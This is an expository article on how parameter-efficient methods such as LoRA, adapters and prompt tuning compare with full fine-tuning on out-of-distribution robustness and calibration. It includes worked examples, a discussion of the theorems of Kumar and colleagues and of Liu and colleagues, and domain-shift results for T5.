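# Robustness and calibration after parameter-efficient and full fine-tuning

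## What is compared and how it is measured

Fine-tuning takes a neural network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images and trains it further to perform a particular task. Full fine-tuning trains all of the network's weights. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of numbers, often less than one per cent of the total, and leaves most or all of the original weights frozen (unchanged). The two often reach similar accuracy on test data that resembles the training data. Researchers have also compared how well they perform on data from unfamiliar sources, on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, and with few training examples, and how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The findings conflict, partly because "parameter-efficient" and "robust" each cover several things.

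### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A neural network is a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a list of numbers called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, and training changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error.

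Pretraining trains a model on a very large general dataset, before anyone has chosen a final task. A language model may learn to predict the next word, as GPT-3 did, or to restore words that its developers have blanked out, as BERT and RoBERTa did. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the text contains the answers. All three models are transformers, a type of network whose attention layers combine the vector for each word with the vectors for other words.

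Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and uses a smaller set of examples for the task, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable. For classification, the developer usually adds an output layer that turns the last activations into one score per class. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as moving the parameters from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. Each task therefore needs its own full copy of the model, which takes 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) derives ΔΦ from a far smaller set of trained parameters. *Adapters* (2023), a paper on a software library for such methods, notes that these can be new parameters or a selection of the old ones. The inventors of these methods mostly wanted to save storage and memory. The low-rank method in *LoRA*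 cut the file for each GPT-3 task to about 35 megabytes and the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

### What each method trains

Linear probing freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new linear output layer. It belongs to a wider family of methods that Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, write as χᵥ(φ_w(x)). Here φ is the pretrained network with weights w, x is its input, and χ is a new function with parameters v that takes the network's output. Training changes only v, and in linear probing χ is a single linear layer.

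An adapter is a module inside the network that compresses an activation of d numbers to a much smaller m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original activation. It has 2md + d + m parameters. Its weights start near zero, so at first it passes its input through almost unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues put two adapters in every transformer layer and also trained the normalisation parameters and the output layer. On GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, their adapted BERT averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, with 3.6% as many trained parameters per task. Some later papers, including *Adapters*, use the word for the whole PEFT family, so a paper that mentions adapters in its title may have tested a different method.

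LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps a pretrained weight matrix W and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W + (α/r)BA

W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros, so the update is zero when training begins. The constant α sets the strength of the update, and dividing by r keeps that strength from depending mainly on the rank. The choice of α still matters in practice, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that favour setting it to 2r. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives example sizes of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns for W and a rank of 8. At those sizes, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the about 16.8 million in W. After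 training, the developer can add the product into W permanently, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. A language model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few trained vectors before those for the text. Unlike the words of a written prompt, these vectors need not correspond to anything in the vocabulary. In T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, five of them contain 20,480 numbers. Prefix tuning places trained vectors at every layer as well as at the input.

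Two even simpler methods are *BitFit* and IA3. *BitFit* (2021) trains only the bias terms and the output layer. Liu, Tam and colleagues introduced IA3 in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). IA3 uses learned vectors to rescale, element by element, the keys and values (the quantities from which an attention layer computes its combinations) and the inner activations of the feed-forward layers. The vectors start as all ones, so they don't change the model's function at first.

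Hu and colleagues tried most of these methods on GPT-3, so the methods' counts can be compared on the same model. The percentages below follow from the published counts and file sizes.

| Method | Parameters trained on GPT-3 | Share of GPT-3 | Share of another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175,256 million | 100% | 100% |
| Adapters | 7.1 or 40.1 million | 0.004% or 0.02% | 3.6% of BERT-large |
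| LoRA | 4.7 or 37.7 million | 0.003% or 0.02% | 0.2% of RoBERTa-base |
| Prompt tuning (vectors at the input) | 3.2 million | 0.002% | 0.0002% of T5-XXL |
| Prefix tuning | 20.2 million | 0.01% | 0.1% of GPT-2 medium |
| BitFit | 14.2 million | 0.008% | 0.09% of BERT-base |
| IA3 | no figure | no figure | 0.01% of T0 (11 billion parameters) |

The share of parameters that PEFT methods train tends to shrink as models grow. Doubling the width of a square weight matrix quadruples its size but only doubles the size of a LoRA update of the same rank. PEFT methods differ in how well they work. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters, whereas Liu and colleagues could not get reasonable accuracy from it on a 3-billion-parameter model, with other datasets and only a few dozen examples per task. A result for one PEFT method is therefore weak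 evidence about another.

### Frozen weights, changed function

Fine-tuning can change the function a network computes even when the pretrained weights are frozen. With LoRA, a layer that used to output Wx now outputs Wx + (α/r)BAx. The next layer then receives a different input, so its output changes even if its weights are frozen, and the change carries through to the end of the network. With a learned prompt, the attention layers mix the prompt vectors into the vectors for the words, so every activation from the first attention layer onwards can change. Linear probing is the exception, because every activation below the new output layer is exactly what the pretrained model would have produced for the same input.

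Training a small number of parameters does not guarantee a weak effect either. Hu and colleagues examined a rank-4 update to one attention matrix in GPT-3 and measured sizes by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The update had a size of 6.91, compared with 61.95 for the pretrained matrix. But in the few directions where the update acted, the pretrained matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was more than 20 times as large. They also note that LoRA roughly recovers the expressive power of full fine-tuning when it is applied to every matrix at full rank and the biases are trained too.

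The two approaches thus differ in degree, and experiments have to establish by how much. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* reviews some experiments in which LoRA shifted a language model's word probabilities less than full fine-tuning did and erased less of what the model had known. The usual argument for freezing weights builds on this finding, on the grounds that features that fine-tuning has not distorted may still be useful on data that the fine-tuning set never covered.

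### Four kinds of test

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data, and out-of-distribution data come from a different one. The most common out-of-distribution test is a change of domain, where the inputs look different but the task and its classes stay the same. For example, in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to decide whether two questions from the QQP dataset mean the same thing, then tested it on paraphrases from Twitter. For images, the change might be a new camera, or sketches instead of photographs. A model that is better on familiar data is often better on unfamiliar data too, so accuracy on the new domain partly reflects general accuracy rather than robustness to the change. Some researchers therefore report effective robustness, the out-of-distribution accuracy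 above what a baseline trend predicts from in-distribution accuracy.

In a test on new classes, the experimenter fine-tunes a model on some of a dataset's classes, called the base classes, and then has it sort examples among the classes held back. The test suits models that compare an image with a class name written in words. It can't be used on a classifier with a fixed output layer, which has no score for a class it wasn't trained on. The natural baseline is the zero-shot model, which is the pretrained model without any training on the task's examples. A method can adapt well to new photographs of the base classes and still perform worse than this baseline on the held-back classes.

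Adversarial tests use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the model err, though a person would still answer correctly. The attacker often finds these alterations with a program that uses the model's outputs to guide the search. Accuracy in a new domain is an average over inputs that nobody chose for their difficulty, whereas accuracy under attack is measured on the worst alterations the attacker could find within set limits. This second measure depends on the strength of the search as well as on the model, so a high score against a weak attack is little evidence of robustness.

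The fourth kind of test measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Accuracy alone gives no information about calibration, because a model in a new domain may stay accurate but become far too confident, or lose accuracy while its confidence falls to match.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from calibration, though the two are easily confused because both use the model's confidence. A model that has a confidence of 0.7 on every input and is right 70% of the time in each of two domains is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling the domains apart. Some inputs also fall outside the task entirely. He, Chen and Zhu fed Wikipedia passages to the model they had trained on pairs of questions. No label is correct for such a passage, so the only test is whether the model's confidence is suitably low.

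### Measuring confidence

A classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

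With a finite test set one has to group predictions of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts them into bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in that bin, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Zero is the best value.

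In an invented example, a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 51 right, so its accuracy is 0.85 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.65 and gets 28 right, so its accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The first group is overconfident (average confidence above accuracy) and the second is underconfident (average confidence below accuracy), but ECE discards this direction because it uses the absolute value of each gap. If the model had got 24 of the 40 right instead of 28, both groups would have been overconfident and the ECE would still have been 0.08. The direction matters to users because they may rely on an overconfident model's wrong answers or needlessly check an underconfident model's good ones. Readers can't tell from ECE alone which problem a model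 has; they also need its average confidence and accuracy.

Two other properties of ECE limit comparisons between papers. First, its value depends on the bins. If all 100 invented predictions go into one bin, the gaps partly cancel, leaving 0.83 − 0.79 = 0.04. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, and He, Chen and Zhu used 10. Second, ECE does not measure accuracy. A model that guesses between two equally common classes, with confidence 0.5 each time, has an ECE of zero, the best possible value.

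Neural networks are usually overconfident, and Guo and colleagues suggest how training can cause this. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence in them, which makes it too confident on test examples. Their 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, caution that overfitting may not fully explain overconfidence, since theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

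Temperature scaling corrects confidence after training by dividing all the logits by one positive number, the temperature, which the developer fits on held-out labelled data. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. On the CIFAR-100 classifier, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3%. It would help less with the invented model above, where one group needs lower confidence and the other needs higher, because a single temperature moves both in the same direction. The fit can also fail when the held-out set is very small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no mistakes on that set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes confidence towards certainty.

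Temperature scaling assumes that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution, so a temperature fitted in one domain may be wrong in another. It is still useful for comparing models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examines confidence both before and after scaling, because general overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences between models. If a fully fine-tuned model has a worse ECE than a LoRA model, and the difference disappears once each has its own temperature, then full fine-tuning caused miscalibration that a single parameter can correct.

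## Theory: why freezing weights could help or hurt

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied a two-layer linear model in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They proved that full fine-tuning can do worse out-of-distribution than linear probing, which freezes the pretrained features, even when full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Within or Look Beyond?*, reach the opposite conclusion about PEFT, arguing from their own theorems that training fewer parameters makes a model easier to disturb.

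### How training distorts features

Kumar and colleagues' model predicts a number from an input x:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The pretrained k × d matrix B turns the d numbers in the input x into k features, and the output layer, a vector v, takes a weighted sum of them. Linear probing trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both v and B. The same ideal v⋆ and B⋆ give the correct answer, v⋆ᵀB⋆x, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and pretraining has already brought B close to B⋆.

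Training lowers the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient of this error with respect to B is 2(f(x) − y)vxᵀ, so each training example changes B only along its own input x. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu keep their pretrained values. Training therefore changes the features only in directions that the training data cover. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion.

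The harm starts with the output layer v, which developers usually initialise at zero or at random. The first predictions are therefore far off, and training corrects them by changing v and B together. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ never changes, so v can't move far unless B moves too. If v ends up far from v⋆, the model makes errors in the uncovered directions, where the features still have their pretrained values and need an output layer close to v⋆. If v gets close to v⋆, B must have changed a lot in the covered directions, and the model makes errors there instead.

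### A worked example

Suppose the model has two inputs and one feature, and predicts v(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂). The correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has found the right feature weights, B₁ = B₂ = 1, and v starts at 0. Every training example has x₂ = 0, so the training data contain no information about the effect of x₂.

Linear probing keeps B₁ at 1 and raises v until vB₁ = 1, so v = 1. The model then correctly predicts 1 on the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

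Full fine-tuning also ends with vB₁ = 1, but it raises both v and B₁. B₂ stays at 1 because its gradient is always zero. Gradient flow keeps v² − B₁² at its starting value of −1, and substituting B₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v = 0.786 and B₁ = 1.272. The model is still right on (1, 0), but on (0, 1) it predicts 0.786 instead of 1. Stopping early would increase this error, because the prediction on (0, 1) equals v, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.786.

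The ranking changes if the pretrained features are poor, because freezing them also preserves their errors. If B₁ starts at 0.5 instead of 1, linear probing has to raise v to 2 to fit the training data, and it predicts 2 on (0, 1). Full fine-tuning can correct B₁ and ends with v = 0.94, so it predicts 0.94.

### The theorem and its conditions

The general theorem has training inputs that span m of the d dimensions, where m is less than d − k. Kumar and colleagues suggest sizes such as d = 10,000, m = 5,000 and k = 100. (The example above is too small to satisfy this condition, but the mechanism is the same.) The unfamiliar inputs must vary in directions outside the span of the training inputs. At every moment of training, the out-of-distribution error L of full fine-tuning then satisfies

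√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

- σ measures how much the unfamiliar inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and the directions that the training data miss. Its cosine is zero if some combination of the features depends only on covered directions.
- w⋆ = B⋆ᵀv⋆ holds the true coefficients of the inputs.
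- φ measures how badly the output layer starts: φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|, where v₀ is its starting value.
- ε is the error in the pretrained features.

With perfect features, ε is zero and the bound is positive, whereas linear probing has exactly zero error. Kumar and colleagues also prove that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the out-of-distribution error of linear probing becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning. This second result assumes that the training data covers part of every direction the features use. In-distribution, full fine-tuning almost surely has a lower error than linear probing if the frozen features can't express the exact answer, because it can adjust them.

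The bound subtracts ε, so it falls below zero when the features are poor enough, and then it rules out nothing. Kumar and colleagues subtract ε because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning could cancel out, though they think this unlikely. The theorem guarantees errors in only some of the uncovered directions, and they conjecture that there are errors in all of them.

### Does it happen in real networks?

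Kumar and colleagues tested the predictions on image classifiers, with six training datasets and ten out-of-distribution test sets. Most of the models were ResNet-50 networks. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used a vision transformer from CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
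|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten out-of-distribution sets, but the average gap of seven points comes largely from three of them. On DomainNet, where models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings, linear probing led by 79.7% to 55.5%. It led by about 18 points on each of two altered versions of ImageNet. The average gap on the other seven sets is only about one point, partly because full fine-tuning won by almost ten on CIFAR-10.1. DomainNet also illustrates the trade-off imperfectly, since linear probing won there in-distribution as well. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its training set of about 20,000 examples may have been too small for full fine-tuning.

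Full fine-tuning won on only two sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. Both closely imitate the original test data, so these exceptions are consistent with the theory. The results also depended on feature quality. On Living-17, which tests recognition of animals from unfamiliar subgroups, such as polar bears after training on black bears, linear probing scored 82.2% and full fine-tuning 77.8%. With an older pretrained model that had weaker features, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 71% to 66%.

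Full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3% accuracy on out-of-distribution test data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing, even when that data was used to choose the learning rate and stopping point. Ordinary overfitting late in training therefore can't explain the gap. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. In the linear model, features don't move at all in directions the training data doesn't cover, but real photographs of unfamiliar animals evidently share many directions with the training photographs.

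### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

The quantity φ in the theorem suggests a remedy, which is to start the output layer close to the ideal one. The output layer then has to change little during fine-tuning, and so the features change little too. Developers can do this by linear probing before fine-tuning all the weights, a procedure Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. In the worked example, linear probing gives v = 1 and zero training error. All the gradients are then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the prediction on (0, 1) stays correct.

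Kumar and colleagues' proof that LP-FT works covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone would already be enough. For imperfect features, they have a lower bound on the error of ordinary fine-tuning but no upper bound on that of LP-FT. The evidence that LP-FT helps with imperfect features is therefore experimental. LP-FT had the best average accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and on Living-17 it moved the features less than a tenth as far as ordinary full fine-tuning did. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, since the two methods were given equal computation on ImageNet.

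These results suggest that the problem is a poor starting point for the output layer. They don't show that training many parameters is harmful in itself, because LP-FT trains every weight and still beats linear probing out-of-distribution. The argument should be weaker for a language model fine-tuned to generate text than for a classifier with a new, random output layer, because the developer normally keeps the language model's pretrained output layer. With CLIP, the developer can also avoid a random start by building the initial output layer from the written class names.

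### Does the argument extend to PEFT?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that their theory may explain why lightweight fine-tuning does better under distribution shift. But the theorem compares only linear probing with full fine-tuning. Most PEFT methods change the features inside the network, and some can distort features even in the two-layer model.

In the worked example, B has only one row, so any change to it has rank 1, and a rank-1 LoRA update can reach every B that full fine-tuning can. LoRA's rank limit is mild in larger versions of the model too, because the gradient with respect to B is v multiplied by a row vector, which has rank 1 however many features there are.

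LoRA does follow a different path to its solution. Suppose it adds c(a₁, a₂) to the frozen features (1, 1), with c starting at zero and a₁ and a₂ at random values, as is usual. The training data never involve x₂, so a₂ keeps its random value. But c grows, and B₂ = 1 + ca₂ changes with it. Full fine-tuning leaves B₂ alone, whereas LoRA changes it by an amount that depends on chance. Gradient flow gives these results when v starts at 0:

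| Method | v | B₁ | B₂ | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.79 |
| LoRA, a starts at (1, 1) | 0.781 | 1.281 | 1.271 | 0.99 |
| LoRA, a starts at (1, −1) | 0.781 | 1.281 | 0.729 | 0.57 |
| LoRA, a starts at (0.1, −0.1) | 0.994 | 1.006 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

If a₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average prediction is 0.78, about the same as for full fine-tuning, and the scatter around that average adds error. The last row is much better because small values of a make the update grow more slowly. Most of the learning then happens in the output layer before the features have moved, much as in linear probing. All three LoRA models have the same rank and the same number of parameters, so neither rank nor parameter count determines the distortion. Practical training is even less predictable, because common optimisers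 such as Adam rescale the gradients and may cancel the slowing effect of small a.

The position of the trained parameters also matters. A linear adapter placed after B receives only the pretrained features, so the model can still only combine them, as linear probing does. If those features are perfect and the training data cover part of every direction they use, a model that fits the training data is right everywhere. BitFit is similarly safe in this model, because a trained bias shifts the features of every input by the same amount. Neither guarantee holds in a deep nonlinear network, because a change in one layer passes through all the later ones.

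How much fine-tuning distorts a large language model's features depends partly on how far it moves the model. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* notes that fine-tuning methods often encourage a model to stay close to its pretrained state. With an explicit penalty on the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a neural tangent kernel. This kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of the model's outputs on them, and it stays fixed during training. A model in this regime keeps nearly the same features. Kumar and colleagues mention extending their theory to this regime as future work, so how much distortion remains there is an open question.

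### The case against training few parameters

Liu and colleagues begin with the set of solutions that each approach can reach. If a PEFT method trains far fewer parameters than the model has weights, its solutions form a vanishingly small subset of the full space of weights. This is true for methods such as LoRA and BitFit, whose updates are equivalent to changes in the existing weights. It is less clear for adapters and learned prompts, which add operations or inputs to the original network.

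The best full fine-tuning solution is therefore at least as good as the best LoRA solution on any data. But training finds a solution that fits the training data, which may not be the best one on unfamiliar data. Restricting training to a smaller set of solutions may exclude bad ones as well as good ones. Linear probing also reaches only a subset of the solutions open to full fine-tuning, yet in the worked example it alone gets the unfamiliar input right.

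The subset argument matters more for tasks that require a large change. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues report 30.0% accuracy for a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 22.9% for LoRA. With 70 billion parameters, the gap was only one point (62.0% and 61.0%). These in-distribution results fit the view that a small update can lack capacity, though other differences in training could also contribute.

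Another theorem by Liu and colleagues limits how far fine-tuning can move a model's output. The limit grows with the size of the weight changes in each layer, but they interpret it as a limit on the number of trained parameters, which is a different quantity because a single parameter can change by a large amount. The proof also replaces the size of the activations entering each layer with the size of the original input, which is valid only if the earlier layers don't enlarge the activations. A tight limit could just as well favour PEFT, because a model that moves less preserves more of its pretrained behaviour.

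### The claim about sensitivity

The theorem that bears most directly on robustness is their fourth, which concludes that a disturbance ε always raises the loss more after PEFT than after full fine-tuning. In the 2025 preprint, Liu and colleagues split ε into a part ε∥ inside the subspace that PEFT can reach and a part ε⊥ at right angles to it. They approximate the two changes in loss as

full fine-tuning: ½ εᵀH⁻¹ε

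PEFT: ½ ε∥ᵀH_Φ⁺ε∥ + ε⊥ᵀ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, H is the Hessian (the matrix of the loss's second derivatives), and H_Φ⁺ is the inverse of the Hessian restricted to the PEFT subspace.

Replacing ε⊥ with −ε⊥ flips the sign of the last term. For small disturbances, this term outweighs the others, which shrink with the square of ε, so whenever it isn't zero, some disturbances raise the loss less after PEFT. The proof avoids this problem by choosing the ε⊥ that makes the expression largest. This shows at most that PEFT is more sensitive to some disturbances, but the theorem is about all of them.

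The comparison fails even without that term. The proof assumes that ε∥ᵀH_Φ⁺ε∥ is at least as large as ε∥ᵀH⁻¹ε∥, but for a positive definite Hessian the inequality is reversed. For example, if the Hessian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a PEFT method can train only the first weight, and the disturbance is ε = (1, 0), then the restricted Hessian is 2 and the formula for PEFT gives ½ × 1/2 = 0.25. The top-left entry of H⁻¹ is 2/3, so the formula for full fine-tuning gives ½ × 2/3 = 0.33. By the preprint's own formulas, PEFT is less sensitive than full fine-tuning.

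Even a correct proof would not establish robustness to altered inputs. The proof adds the disturbance ε, a vector in weight space, to the gradient. An attacker who changes a few words in a sentence changes the input x, not the weights. Connecting the two would require knowing how a change in the input affects the network's output, and the theorem has no term for this. Liu and colleagues' experiments on adversarial text are separate evidence about robustness, but the theorem doesn't explain their results.

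### Bounds that count parameters

Generalisation bounds limit the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its expected error on new ones. In a simple form, the gap is on the order of √(p/N), where p is the number of trained parameters and N is the number of examples. Liu and colleagues use this form to compare how much each approach gains from more data, splitting its expected error into the lowest error it could reach and the generalisation gap.

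With p = 10,000 for full fine-tuning, p = 100 for PEFT and a million examples, the gaps are on the order of 0.1 and 0.01. Four million examples halve both, reducing the gap by 0.05 for full fine-tuning and by only 0.005 for PEFT. Full fine-tuning still has the larger gap, so it can achieve lower error than PEFT only if the lowest error it could reach is below PEFT's by more than the difference between the two gaps. Full fine-tuning therefore benefits more from additional data partly because its gap is larger to begin with.

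Under this bound, the gain from a single extra example is √(d/k) times as large for full fine-tuning as for PEFT, where d and k are here the numbers of parameters that full fine-tuning and PEFT train. The preprint gives this ratio as k/d, much less than one. That appears to be inverted, since the accompanying text says that PEFT gains less, and the derivation has also lost a square root. Even the corrected ratio compares two upper limits on error, and the actual errors can fall at different rates from their limits.

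Bounds of this kind are often too loose to be useful. With 100 million trained parameters and 10,000 examples, √(p/N) is 100, but an error rate can't exceed 1. With 100,000 parameters, √(p/N) is still about 3.

A more informative approach measures how far the model has moved from its pretrained state. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound, which concerns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

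√[ (D + log(N/δ)) / 2N ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of weights after fine-tuning differs from a distribution centred on the pretrained weights. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.07 for a divergence of 100 and 0.22 for a divergence of 1,000.

The number of trained parameters doesn't appear in this formula. Rostami and colleagues approximate D by the squared distance the weights have moved, counting movement more heavily in directions where a small change strongly affects the model's predictions. Freezing a layer stops it from adding to the total. A PEFT method can still have a larger divergence than full fine-tuning if its few parameters move a long way in sensitive directions and full fine-tuning hardly changes the weights. Rostami and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence alone doesn't justify freezing a layer, because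 training it further may still be useful. The bound adds the gap to the training error, and freezing too early can raise the training error by more than it lowers the gap.

Both kinds of bound assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. In the worked example, that means new inputs also have x₂ = 0. Linear probing and full fine-tuning both have zero error on all such inputs, so no amount of in-distribution data could distinguish them. But on the input (0, 1), linear probing predicts 1 and full fine-tuning predicts 0.786. A guarantee for data from a different distribution needs a further assumption that relates that distribution to the training distribution. Kumar and colleagues assume that the same ideal features B⋆ and output layer v⋆ give the right answer on both.

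## Language models trained in one domain and tested in another

Experiments are needed to show whether real text satisfies the assumptions behind such theorems. In the most direct test, researchers adapt one pretrained language model twice on the same dataset, once by full fine-tuning and once by a PEFT method, and test both versions on data from other sources. Differences in pretraining, training examples or test questions then can't explain a difference in scores, but the learning rate and other settings still can, because they differ between the methods. The ranking of the two methods may also change with a different model or different test sets.

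### Question answering with T5

Lester and colleagues first claimed that prompt tuning resists domain shift. They reasoned that freezing a model's weights preserves its general understanding of language and makes it less able to memorise particular words and accidental patterns in the training data. To test this, they trained T5 on SQuAD, a set of about 88,000 questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia passages, and tested it on six other question-answering datasets. They decided when to stop training by the score on SQuAD's validation questions, so the six other datasets did not influence the models.

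The scores below are F1, which for question answering measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Each is the average of three training runs, reported with the standard deviation.

| Test set | Source of the text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | Wikipedia | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
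| BioASQ | Biomedical articles | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | School exams | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

The two methods match on SQuAD, so better general accuracy can't explain a lead on other datasets. Prompt tuning leads by an average of 2.0 points across the six out-of-distribution sets, but the entire lead comes from TextbookQA. On the other five, it trails by an average of 0.1 points. It wins on four of the six sets, but if each method were equally likely to win on each set, prompt tuning would win at least four about a third of the time.

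Prompt tuning looks slightly better when the variation between runs is taken into account. Its leads on BioASQ and RE are small but clearly larger than that variation, whereas its deficits on DuoRC and DROP could easily be due to chance. The gap on TextbookQA is also too large to be due to chance, though scores varied more there than on any other dataset. Three runs aren't enough to tell whether TextbookQA is typical of large shifts or unusual in some way. Lester and colleagues suggest that prompt tuning gains more when the shift is larger, and point out that DROP shares its source with SQuAD. But RE shares that source too, and prompt tuning does better there, while it does worse on DuoRC, whose questions are about films. A study of 350 question-answering models, covered in the next section, is better suited to finding such patterns.

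Lester and colleagues don't state which of the five T5 sizes, from 77 million to 11 billion parameters, they used for this test. They report 18 training runs for all their domain-shift experiments, which is exactly enough to train one size three times with each of two methods on each of three training sets. The experiment therefore can't show whether robustness changes with scale, even though prompt tuning's performance on their main benchmark depended on scale.

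The two versions may also have started from different weights. In the main benchmark, prompt tuning started from a T5 model that had been trained for 100,000 extra steps to continue ordinary text, while full fine-tuning started from the public model without those steps. If the domain-shift test followed the same design, the extra training could account for some of the difference.

### Paraphrase detection

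Lester and colleagues also tested transfer between two paraphrase datasets, QQP (pairs of questions from Quora) and MRPC (pairs of sentences from news articles). After training on QQP, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy on MRPC and full fine-tuning reached 73.1%. After training on MRPC, prompt tuning reached 75.4% accuracy on QQP and full fine-tuning 74.9%, but full fine-tuning had the higher F1 (70.9 against 69.7). For classification, F1 combines the share of the model's "paraphrase" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases it finds. The two training sets differ a hundredfold in size, which may also affect the comparison.

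About 68% of the pairs in MRPC's validation set are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have an accuracy of 68% and an F1 of 81.2, the same F1 as full fine-tuning. Only 37% of the pairs in QQP are paraphrases, so a model trained on QQP may predict "paraphrase" too rarely on MRPC. Prompt tuning's lead could therefore partly reflect a better-placed decision threshold rather than a better ability to recognize when two sentences mean the same thing.

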